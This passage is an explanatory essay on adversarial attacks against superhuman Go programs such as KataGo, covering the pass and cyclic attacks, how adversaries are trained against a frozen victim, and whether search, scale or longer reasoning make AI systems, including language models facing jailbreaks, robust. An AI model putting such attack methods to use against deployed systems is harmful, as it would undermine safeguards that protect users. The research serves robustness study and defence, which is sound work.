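# Do more search and larger networks make superhuman AI systems robust to adversaries?

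## How a superhuman Go program chooses its moves, and how it was beaten

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working when someone deliberately looks for situations in which it fails. Most tests instead measure average performance, and a system can perform well on average without being robust. The board game Go has become a standard setting for studying this gap. The best Go programs play far better than any human, yet researchers have trained opponents that beat them almost every time, even though beginners can beat those opponents. Does such a weakness go away when the program looks further ahead before each move, or runs on a larger or better-trained network? The same question arises for language models, which have grown in size and now often reason at length before they answer. Understanding the evidence requires a little knowledge of Go and a fairly exact idea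 of how a Go program picks a move.

### The rules that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board.

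A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Groups usually live by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but can fill only one per turn and may not keep a stone in the first because it would have no liberties. A group that cannot make two eyes or connect to a living group is normally dead, even while its stones are still on the board. When two groups without eyes enclose each other, the one that runs out of liberties first is captured, so players count liberties to work out which group that will be.

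A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side scores the points it occupies or surrounds, and White receives a few extra points for moving second. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer matches often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this agreement. In the variant discussed below, the computer removes enemy stones only where it can prove the surrounding territory is safe, and otherwise counts the board as it stands.

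### KataGo's network and its search

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its training starts from random play and uses no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and produces several outputs, two of which determine how it plays. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from there.

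The program trains by self-play. Two copies of the current network play each other, and on each turn a search procedure uses both heads to look ahead. Afterwards the policy head learns to reproduce the moves the search favoured, and the value head learns to predict who won. Search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, so imitating the search improves the policy, which in turn improves the next round of search. The main run Wu reported took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers have since continued the training on a much larger scale. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest network of 2022 had trained for at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 processor) and on some 57 million games. Nearly everything such a network has learned comes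 from positions that arise when it plays itself, so it gets very little practice at positions that two strong, similar players would rarely create.

The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. One cycle goes like this:

1. Start from the current position and pick a move with the formula given below. Do the same at the position that results, taking the side of whichever player is to move, and continue down the tree.
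2. Stop on reaching a position that the tree does not yet contain, and add it.
3. Run the network on the new position to get a value estimate and a probability for each move from there.
4. Carry the value back up the path, updating the average value and the count of every move along it.

The formula in the first step picks the move c with the highest

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far beneath move c, P(c) is the probability the policy head gave it, n(c) is the number of cycles that have gone through it, and N is the sum of n(c) over all the moves available at that position. The first term favours moves with a high average value so far, and the second favours moves that have a high probability from the policy head but have had few cycles through them.

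A visit is one such cycle (Wu calls it a "playout"), and how much a Go program searches is usually measured in visits per move. With one visit, the program doesn't look ahead and plays directly from its policy head. With more visits, it repeats the cycle until they are used up, then picks a move at random, weighted towards the one the search went through most often.

Both terms of the formula depend on the network, so search can take very long to try a move that the network has badly underrated. Suppose the policy head gives an untried move a probability of 1%. After 100 visits to the position, the move's second term is 1.1 × 0.01 × 10, or 0.11. For an untried move with a probability of 0.01%, the term reaches 0.11 only after a million visits. Search will eventually try every move, but even then it relies on the value head to judge what follows, unless it reaches the end of the game.

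### How strong the program is

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the 2022 network in two ways. On the online server KGS, a slightly earlier network playing without search ranked about level with a top-100 European player. They also linked match results between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This gave the network an Elo rating of about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. (A 400-point Elo gap means roughly ten wins for every loss.) With eight visits per move, the estimate rose to about 3,063, within the world's top 500, and with 512 visits it rose to about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human of the time.

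The program therefore passes every human player somewhere between eight and 512 visits. Wang and colleagues put the threshold at 128 visits, while *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 64. The difference hardly matters for experiments that run to thousands or millions of visits. However, the Elo chain assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. The attacks violate this assumption, so "superhuman" here has to mean superhuman against ordinary opponents.

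### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang and colleagues set out to train an adversary, an agent whose only purpose is to beat one particular system, the victim, which stays fixed throughout. The adversary plays by the normal rules of Go. It has gray-box access to the victim, meaning that it can feed any position to the victim's network and read the output but cannot see the weights. Anyone who can run their own copy of a Go program has this much access, so the assumption is realistic for open-source software.

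Wang and colleagues used what they call victim-play, because ordinary self-play trains a player to be good in general, and they wanted one that exploits a particular victim. The adversary plays many games against a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from its own turns, so that it doesn't learn to imitate the victim.

The search also has to change. A normal program predicts its opponent's replies by assuming the opponent would play as it does, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. Adversarial MCTS treats positions where the adversary is to move in the usual way, but where the victim is to move, it samples a reply from the victim's own policy head. These predictions are imperfect, because a victim that searches will often play a better move than its raw policy suggests. A more accurate version runs a full search for the victim at each of those positions, but this multiplies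 the computation by the victim's visit count, so Wang and colleagues mostly used the policy-head version, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

An adversary that starts from random weights loses virtually every game against a strong program, which gives it little to learn from. KataGo's training method helps because it also has the network predict details such as who ends up owning each point of the board, and the adversary can learn to predict these even from lost games. The researchers also used a curriculum, starting the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo from its public training history and moving to a later version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they began to raise the victim's visits, from one to 131,072 in the longest run.

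The adversary's network was small, needing about a fiftieth of the computation that the victim's needed to evaluate a position. This matters because a better Go program trained with more computation than KataGo would also beat it, but that would not be considered an attack.

### The pass attack

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of what KataGo's training took, and won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the large area that KataGo controlled. A human would consider those stones dead and KataGo far ahead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones prevented that area from counting as KataGo's territory, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

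KataGo had trained on the rules under which it lost, and Wang and colleagues had configured it to use them, though the loss looks like a quibble about scoring. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo play in a more human way. For these reasons they reject some observers' suspicion that it had simply learned to pass as a polite human would. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, the value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% every time, and the network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average when the program was one move from losing by about 86. The adversary's own, much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can judge these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged them because they were too unlike anything in its self-play.

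They then repaired the fault by hand, adding a rule that forbids KataGo to pass until its only remaining legal moves lie inside its own "pass-alive" territory. Such territory stays safe however many moves in a row the opponent makes, and an algorithm from 1976 can identify it exactly. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games against the repaired program. Even without the repair, a few dozen visits of search are enough to stop it. But in some standoffs whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The repaired program can't pass in these positions, so it plays and loses the stones.

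### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues next ran the same training procedure against the repaired victim. This took far more compute, 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of the compute used to train the victim. Most of it went to running the victim's search. The resulting adversary used a different strategy, which also works against victims that search.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group, the victim surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds the victim's stones. Those stones now form a ring, with the adversary's stones inside and outside it, and the adversary closes in until it captures the whole ring. The name "cyclic attack" comes from this shape.

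In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, the adversary slowly trapped KataGo, which was playing Black at 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo's estimated chance of winning was already above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of stones in one quarter of the board that would normally be judged dead. Elsewhere it kept close to the edges and let KataGo take the centre. From move 74 it used the dead stones as the core of an encirclement, and over more than a hundred moves it surrounded the black stones in the top left, which had by then joined into a ring. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a person who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere. After move 189 the ring could not be saved, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

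In the games the adversary wins, the value head typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. That estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. A human could defend easily. Tseng and colleagues point out that it is enough to first capture the small group inside the ring, which has few liberties and no way to defend itself.

Wu has suggested that the network misjudges rings because it counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, the information would keep circulating without the network detecting the repetition, so the same liberties would count several times and the group would look very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for the role of the ring. In a position from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This did not change the best moves, the liberty counts or the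 fate of any group, but the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically. The ring shape itself therefore triggers the error, but double counting is still a hypothesis about why.

Either way, this is a blind spot, meaning a class of situations that a system consistently gets wrong although it is excellent on average. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, so the blind spot had almost no effect on KataGo's results until an opponent began creating rings on purpose.

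### Exploitation, not better play

The cyclic adversary wins 97% of its games against a superhuman program, but it is plainly not a stronger player. One of its creators, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. The team also let the public play it on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. The adversary still modelled its human opponents as if they were KataGo, which may have weakened its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the attack already transfers poorly between different versions of KataGo.

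The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. Game theorists call this kind of relation non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a single rating for each player cannot describe it.

A strong human player can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's game records. He then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time and had no connection to the team. He also beat it after giving it three, five and finally nine free stones at the start. A human professional given nine stones would expect to beat any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. Fifteen games is a small sample and Pelrine is a strong player, so these wins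 alone don't prove that anyone could do it. But they show that the adversary had found a general idea that a person can learn from examples and adapt to a new board, which is much more worrying than a memorised sequence of moves.

Game theory has a measure for this kind of weakness. The exploitability of a fixed policy is the amount by which the best possible opponent does better against it than perfect play on both sides would allow:

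exploitability(π) = max over all opponents σ of [expected result of σ against π] − value of the game

If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the players take each colour half the time, perfect play by both sides gives each an average score of 0.5. Exploitability then ranges from 0, for a player that no opponent can beat more than half the time, to 0.5, for a player that some opponent always beats. If an adversary wins 97% of its games, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47.

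A trained adversary's win rate gives only a lower bound on a policy's exploitability. Exploitability is defined by the best of all possible opponents, while training produces only the best opponent that a particular method found with a particular budget. A computer can find the true maximum in small games, but not in Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. A high win rate is therefore firm evidence of a weakness, apart from the sampling error in a finite number of games, while a low one may only mean that the attacker did not look hard enough or was attacking something else. The visit count also matters, because the same network plays different moves at one visit and at 4,096 visits and so counts as two policies, each with its own exploitability.

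One adversary's failure is weak evidence that a program is robust. The pass rule cut the pass adversary's win rate from 99.9% to zero, but the next adversary, trained against the repaired program, won all 1,048 of its games when that program played without search.

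## The case that greater capability brings robustness

The cyclic attack works because KataGo misjudges one kind of position. An optimist can reply that all weak players misjudge positions, and that a program with more search or a better network would make fewer of these errors, until an adversary had nothing left to exploit. On this view, KataGo is vulnerable because it isn't good enough yet, and robustness isn't a separate problem.

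The strong version of this view is that increasing visits, network size or reasoning tokens (the pieces of text in which a language model works through a problem before answering) drives the attack success rate towards zero without anyone building a defence. In Go, more exactly, exploitability should tend to zero, and an opponent as weak as the cyclic adversary should end up losing practically every game. The weak version is only that capability helps, so the attack success rate falls but may level off above zero.

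David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, comes close to the strong claim. AlphaGo suffered from what he called "delusions", persistent errors in how it evaluated positions. He told Communications of the ACM that a system has fewer delusions the more its designers trust trial-and-error learning to correct its errors. *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* quotes him recommending "more iterations of reinforcement learning" to fix them. But he was talking about mistakes a program makes on its own, not about opponents trained to provoke them. He also expected later generations with more computing power to beat AlphaZero, and such improvement to continue for at least his lifetime, which suggests that some errors always remain.

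Wang and colleagues reject the strong claim but accept part of the weak one. They chose KataGo as a victim because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) defends the weak claim for longer reasoning in language models, though not for larger models.

### Search corrects the network's mistakes

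The mathematical case for search comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, who introduced a form of MCTS that they named UCT. They treated each position as a row of slot machines, one for each legal move, whose average payouts the player has to learn by trying them. UCT picks the move with the highest

average payoff so far + C × √(ln N / n)

where N counts visits to the position, n counts visits to the move, and C is a constant. If the search neglects a move, n stays put while N rises, so the second term grows until the search comes back to it. However, the logarithm grows slowly, and a move that is inferior by a fixed margin receives only on the order of ln N visits. Inferior moves therefore take up a vanishing share of the total, and the average payoff at the position approaches that of the best move.

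The proof works backwards from the end of the game. One move before the end, the payoffs are actual results, so their average converges to the true value. The averages one move earlier then converge too, and so on back to the current position. The probability of choosing a wrong move there tends to zero as the number of visits grows without limit.

The theorem requires that the game end within a fixed number of moves D, that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that the search multiply its exploration term by D and never stop exploring. The payoffs at the bottom of the tree must also be real ones, not estimates. The theorem covers a single decision-maker in an uncertain world. For two-player games, Kocsis and Szepesvári reversed the sign of the payoffs on the opponent's turns and tested this version on randomly generated game trees, where the share of wrong moves also converged to zero.

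KataGo uses a different formula, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but a similar result should hold. Under KataGo's formula, a move that is worse than the best one by a margin Δ gets roughly 1.1 × P × √N / Δ of the N total visits, where P is the probability from the policy head. As N grows, the move's visit count increases without limit as long as P is above zero, though its share of the total approaches zero. With enough visits, the tree would reach finished games, whose results the value head doesn't have to estimate, and a blind spot in the network would stop mattering.

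Search may need a very large number of visits to find the right move. Kocsis and Szepesvári show that the chance of a wrong move after t visits is at most a constant times t^(−k). If the best move is better than the next by 0.1, k is only about four millionths of a constant whose size they don't give. Their experiments were more encouraging, with the number of visits needed growing roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves available at each turn and D is the number of turns. Even at that rate, a fight 20 moves deep with ten plausible moves at each turn would need about 10^10 visits.

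If the argument is right, a weak adversary's win rate should approach zero as the victim's search visits increase, even if the victim's network never improves. Retraining the adversary shouldn't stop the decline, because the theorem doesn't depend on how the attacker found its strategy.

### Self-play already trains against an adversary

Optimists also expect self-play to remove the network's own weaknesses, because the network trains entirely against an opponent that is trying to beat it. Wang and colleagues, who describe this hope before rejecting it, note that adversarial training (training on examples of attacks) is a somewhat effective defence for image classifiers. Self-play seems to give a network the same kind of training from the start.

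Rock-paper-scissors shows how this could fail and how to repair it. A player that always learns the best reply to its own latest strategy cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. An opponent who knows its current choice can win every time. The player never reaches the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing alone. In that equilibrium, both players choose at random, with each option equally likely. No opponent can do better than break even on average against this mixture, so its exploitability is zero.

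In 1951 the mathematician George Brown suggested a remedy now known as fictitious play, in which each player replies to the average of all the opponent's past choices instead of the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock and keep their current choice when two are equally good, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper twelve times and scissors fifteen times. The runs get longer, but the overall proportions even out. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the gain per round from the best reply to the average falls from 1 after the first round to 0.3 after ten rounds and 0.13 after 46.

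Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this method works in every two-player game with finitely many strategies in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The average strategies get arbitrarily close to guaranteeing the value of the game, but they do so slowly. According to the lecture notes in UCLA's *Approximating the Solution*, the error is thought to shrink no faster in general than one over the square root of the number of rounds. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

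Listing every possible strategy is impractical in a game with many moves, so *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) uses machine learning for both steps of fictitious play. Reinforcement learning finds a good reply to the opponent's average strategy, while supervised learning builds a model of the player's own average strategy. In the paper's poker experiments, the resulting strategies converged to approximate Nash equilibria.

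The replies don't have to be perfect at every step, but Heinrich and colleagues require their shortfall to shrink to zero in the long run. A trained adversary is an attempt at a best reply, so the guarantee holds only if training eventually finds everything an adversary could find, including a strategy as odd as luring the victim into building a ring. KataGo's training also departs from the ideal because the current network plays against itself, and people use a late network rather than an average over the whole training history.

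These objections still allow a weaker prediction, which Wang and colleagues accept: self-play will tend to find the exploits that are easy to discover, and the network will learn to resist them. In the strong version, longer training also removes the remaining exploits, and exploitability falls to zero.

### Cycles may fade near the top

Perfect play in Go needs no randomness, because both players can see the whole board. A perfect player could follow one fixed strategy and never do worse than break even over both colours, so it could not be part of a non-transitive cycle like that of KataGo, novices and the adversary. Such cycles can occur below perfect play, but Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that they quickly become rarer as players improve.

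"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents general skill, and width represents the number of cycles at that level, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because many styles of play counter one another. The shape narrows again near the top, where differences in style matter less and the stronger player usually wins.

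Czarnecki and colleagues used a rather artificial construction to prove that Go contains enormous cycles of strategies. Each player gets half of the board and sends the other a serial number of about 1,000 bits through the order in which it fills that half. Both players then use a table to look up which serial number should win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. They place these strategies in the thick middle of the spinning top because nobody who wanted to win would play this way.

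The narrowing near the top is a hypothesis, supported by evidence from samples of players. For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues assembled around 1,000 computer players with different amounts of search, including some that tried to lose. They computed a Nash equilibrium among them, grouped the players in that equilibrium into a first cluster, removed them and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster contains many players with no clear order among them. The clusters were biggest at middling strength and shrank towards the top. But for Go they used a 3×3 board, and even there the strongest players formed clusters of more than one.

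Records of human games show a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games from two online chess servers. *JiangJun* (2023) examined more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most rock-paper-scissors cycles at average win rates between 0.4 and 0.6, with fewer towards either extreme.

If the hypothesis held without exception, only a strong player could beat a top program, and the win rate of a novice-level adversary should fall to zero as the victim improves. Wang and colleagues point out that the cyclic adversary contradicts this. The sampled players were not trained to beat one particular opponent, so finding few cycles among the strongest of them doesn't rule out an adversary that was. The mathematics doesn't rule one out either. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a higher cluster does at least as well as a lower one when each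 side may mix its members, but a single member of the higher cluster can still lose to a weaker player, and KataGo is a single player. They also warned that learning algorithms may find very weak strategies that happen to beat a given agent, and mentioned the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the computer game Dota 2.

### Larger networks may learn general concepts

A small network may rely on local shortcuts that work in most positions. An example would be the double counting of liberties that Wu suspects causes the ring error. A larger network might represent the whole group as one object and count each liberty once. That would be correct for rings, long chains and shapes that no attacker has thought of yet, so learning this one concept would remove many blind spots at once.

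This argument is more conjectural than the others. Wang and colleagues ask whether gains in average-case performance turn into worst-case robustness. If they do, scaling up the model would also make it more robust. But the ring error loses a network almost no games in self-play, so training may use the extra capacity for something that wins more games. The argument therefore also depends on the general concept being the more useful thing to learn once the network has room for it.

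If greater capability brings robustness, attack success should fall towards zero as the number of parameters grows, even when the attacker trains a new adversary against each larger network. An old attack failing against a larger network is much weaker evidence, because that network may just have different shortcuts.

### More reasoning lets a language model check a request

Zaremba and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, don't expect size to do this for language models. Models have grown massively, they observe, while scaling up training without adversarial examples has brought limited improvements in robustness, if any. They put their hopes in inference-time compute, partly because of a problem with the usual defence. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training of a model f minimises

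average over (x, y) of [ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here x is an input, y the right answer, L the loss, and T the set of changes an attacker could make to the input without changing the right answer. The developer has to know T in advance, but no one knows it for language. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know about, and attackers switch to new ones.

A model that reasons before it answers can compare the request with the rules it is supposed to follow, whatever trick the request contains. Zaremba and colleagues compare the developers to lawmakers and the model to a judge, and argue that judges are more effective when they have enough time to think. Unlike many defences, extra reasoning time also improves performance on ordinary tasks.

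Zaremba and colleagues claim that longer reasoning helps a model only with applying its rules to cases unlike any in its training, and they don't call it a foolproof solution even there. To respond safely under attack, a model must also know the rules, which someone must have written down, and it must separate the parts of its input so that it doesn't treat text on a web page as an instruction from its user. If a rule is vague, more thinking time may not settle what it permits.

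On tasks with unambiguous rules, then, the attack success rate should tend towards zero as reasoning tokens increase, and their experiments with two OpenAI models fit this in many cases, with important exceptions. The comparison with search in Go is loose, because a deep enough search tree reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine who won. A chain of reasoning has no such end point, since the network that may have misread the request also has to judge whether it read it correctly. The convergence proof for tree search therefore does not support the strong claim about reasoning.

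## The case that blind spots remain, or that attacks only become more expensive

Wang and colleagues concluded from their success against KataGo that capability alone doesn't make a system robust, and that robustness needs separate work. Tseng and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, came to a similar view after testing ways to fix KataGo. They argue that average performance can hide a serious weakness, and that self-play does little to expose it. Search doesn't reliably help either, because it relies on the network whose errors it would have to correct.

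### Average performance and worst-case performance

A program's average performance is its expected result over the opponents it normally meets:

average(π) = sum over opponents σ of [how often π meets σ] × [expected result of π against σ]

π's worst-case performance is its result against the opponent that does best against it, and this result also determines its exploitability. A single opponent can determine the worst case even if π meets it so rarely that it has almost no effect on average performance.

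Suppose, for illustration, that misjudged rings made KataGo lose one game in 10,000 against an ordinary opponent of equal strength. A version without the error would win 50.01% of these games instead of 50%, a gain of about 0.07 Elo points. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 100 million games. But an adversary that can produce a ring in every game can use the same error to win almost every time. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did.

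Sceptics expect very capable systems to keep making errors that ordinary people would avoid. This is more specific than the claim that some weakness exists, which is trivially true in Go because perfect play is out of reach and every program must therefore lose to some possible opponent. A definition from Tseng and colleagues captures the sceptics' claim: a system is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could never take over some of its decisions and, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. KataGo fails this test even when the person is an amateur, because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring.

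Tseng and colleagues also regard Go as a favourable case for robustness. The attacker can only make legal moves, the game is adversarial from the start, and playing well against normal opponents doesn't conflict with resisting attacks. If robustness is hard here, they expect it to be harder in open-ended applications. This is plausible but uncertain, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

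### Why self-play may not expose the error

Self-play can correct the ring error only if one copy of the network forms a ring and the other surrounds and captures it. But both copies misjudge rings in the same way, so the opponent will rarely spend dozens of moves surrounding a ring it rates as safe. The ring usually survives, and the value head learns from the result that rings are safe. More games of the same kind may only reinforce the error.

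Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way discourages exploration, and that training can get stuck with a method of judging groups that works except on rings. They reached this explanation by elimination, after finding the same weakness in a differently built network, and they haven't shown that a different training scheme would prevent the weakness. Both teams propose training against a varied population of opponents, which would test this explanation more directly.

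### How the network's errors carry over into the search

Averaging over many positions is a good way to remove errors that are independent of one another. It does nothing for an error that all the positions share. If each evaluation contains a shared error b and an independent error of typical size s, the typical error of an average over k positions is

√(b² + s²/k)

With b = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the error falls only from about 0.51 to 0.50 as the number of positions rises from one to 10,000. A ring causes this kind of error because nearly every position in the tree still contains it, and the value head misjudges it in each. To correct the error, search has to reach positions where the ring is gone, or so close to capture that the network evaluates it correctly.

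The policy head makes these positions hard to reach. KataGo's formula for choosing which move to explore is a version of a rule known as PUCT, which AlphaGo and its successors share. In general form, a move's score is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here c replaces KataGo's constant 1.1, Q is the move's average value so far, P is the move's probability from the policy head, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of visits to the move.

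Take a move that the search has never tried, so that n = 0, and let Δ be the amount by which its Q appears to fall short of the favourite's. The favourite already has most of the visits, which makes its own exploration term negligible. The search therefore tries the new move only when c × P × √N exceeds Δ, or

N > (Δ / (cP))²

With Δ = 0.5, c = 1 and P = 0.001, this comes to 250,000 visits, or 25 million if P is ten times smaller.

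One visit is rarely enough, because the value head may evaluate the resulting position just as badly. If the apparent disadvantage stays at 0.5, the search visits the move a second time after a million total visits and a tenth time after 25 million. If the move only works when another equally unlikely move follows, the position after the first move needs 250,000 visits of its own before the search tries the second move. Reaching that number would take about 1.6 × 10^16 visits at the starting position.

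Search can neglect a move even if it looks no worse than the alternatives. In games it goes on to lose, KataGo often puts its chance of winning above 99%, so many moves may look almost equally good. Search then distributes visits roughly in proportion to P, the probability the policy network assigns to each move, so a line of three moves with a probability of 1% each receives about one visit in a million.

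These figures are a simplified illustration. KataGo actually values an untried move at the current position's average value minus a deduction, which grows with the total policy probability of the moves already tried. The first visit therefore depends on that deduction, not on the value head's estimate for that move. Most moves in a real capturing sequence are obvious replies with a high P, so only the surprising ones cause a long delay. Once the search finds a clear gain, Q rises and further visits follow quickly.

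There is a proof that the delays can multiply with depth. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analysed a chain of D choices between stopping and continuing. Stopping at once pays almost the maximum of 1, stopping later pays steadily less, and only continuing to the very end pays the full 1. If m(d) is the number of visits to the position after d steps, then by the time the search first reaches the end,

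m(d − 1) ≥ (m(d) / (cD))²

where c now includes the policy probability, which they set to one half for each choice. Once the counts are large enough, the number of visits roughly squares with each step back towards the start. For 20 steps and c = 2, their general formula gives a minimum of 2^256 visits, or about 10^77. (They print an even larger number for this example, which doesn't follow from the formula.) A full tree of 20 two-way choices has only about a million endings, so simply checking them all would be far quicker.

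This doesn't contradict the theorem that tree search eventually finds the best move. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) had already shown that UCT, the search method the theorem covers, can make bad choices for an astronomically long time before it settles on the right one. But that result comes from a worst case, a chain of decisions with no opponent, built to mislead the search at every step. The bound also doesn't apply to a program that avoids revisiting finished games. The result shows that no general guarantee of fast correction exists, but it is weak evidence of how long KataGo needs in a typical ring position.

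Less dramatic evidence points the same way. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) tested UCT on artificial game trees with a planted winning strategy that had a few critical moves. The time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of those moves, partly because it scores a move by the average of everything beneath it. If 100,000 visits have given a move an average value of 0.9, and the search then finds a reply that makes it worthless, it takes another 80,000 visits through that reply to bring the average down to 0.5.

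Ramanujan and colleagues also checked 50 grandmaster chess games for traps, which are positions where a natural-looking move gives the opponent a short route to a large advantage. In 52% of the games, they found at least one position where searches two and eight moves deep gave sharply different values for the best move. UCT played chess badly, and they suspected that it did worse than in Go because of the nature of the two games. Tree search works very well in normal Go despite its very poor worst-case bounds. The sceptical argument therefore depends on an opponent who can deliberately create positions where those bounds matter.

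### What more search changed in KataGo's judgement

Wang and colleagues asked whether extra search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. The adversary wins less often against victims that search more, but this could have other causes. The adversary usually predicts the victim's replies without search, so its predictions get worse as the victim searches more. Such a victim also plays differently from those the adversary trained against, and it might form fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare this last possibility to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so seldom eats a poisonous one, but is no better at recognising which are poisonous.

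To get around these problems, they took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move to an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. Their Go expert picked the last point in each game at which KataGo could still have won, choosing positions with a fairly clear right and wrong move. KataGo then searched these positions with more visits. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

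The team selected these ten positions because KataGo initially failed in all of them, so its score could only go up. But the steady rise to eight is unlikely to be due to chance. More search corrects the network's judgement in most of these positions, at visit counts that people can use in practice.

The fully trained adversary, which had trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, set deeper traps than the older one. For 25 wins by the older adversary and 25 by the newer one against KataGo at ten million visits, the team counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game until the capture of the ring. The average was 6.36 moves for the older adversary and 8.36 for the newer one, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. Six of the older adversary's traps were three moves deep, while all of the newer one's were at least five moves deep. KataGo solved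 five of those six traps with 500,000 visits and the sixth with 2.5 million.

The team then gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five. Five positions from lost games aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, but they show that some ring positions remain unsolved at about a hundred times the search normal in computer tournaments.

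The same change appeared during the adversary's training. About 40% of the way through, it was winning by capturing large groups that had nearly run out of liberties, often ones KataGo could have saved a move earlier. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. The adversary then moved on to rings, but its traps became deep enough to beat KataGo with search regularly only towards the end of training. Wang and colleagues' expert estimated that a successful attack at 4,096 visits needed a trap at least three moves deep.

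In an online discussion of later attacks on KataGo, one commenter guessed that some of them exploit the search horizon, the maximum depth the search tree reaches, and asked for an analysis of the games. The attacker would set up a collapse too far ahead for the network to detect, and the network would give the critical moves such low values that the search wouldn't reach it. This is consistent with the deeper traps that Wang and colleagues measured. But the horizon can't explain why the network misjudges the position, or why breaking the ring by changing one stone can dramatically change its evaluation. The attack seems to need both an error in the network and enough depth to hide the consequences from the search.

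If so, more search should defeat any trap of fixed depth, and the attacker has to set deeper ones. The sceptical case holds only if the attacker can keep doing this with reasonable effort.

### Attacks that become more expensive

A middle view is that blind spots remain but become harder to find and exploit as systems grow more capable. Wang and colleagues come close to this view when they call search a valid way to improve robustness but say it won't produce a fully robust program by itself. Tseng and colleagues found that their defences increased the compute needed for a successful attack without making one impossible. On this view, robustness is better measured by the resources an attack takes than treated as a yes-or-no property. Cryptographers judge most ciphers in a similar way, by the computation needed to break them.

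Tseng and colleagues turn this into a definition. The training-compute robustness of a policy π at level p is

R(π, p) = the least compute that can train an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of its games against π

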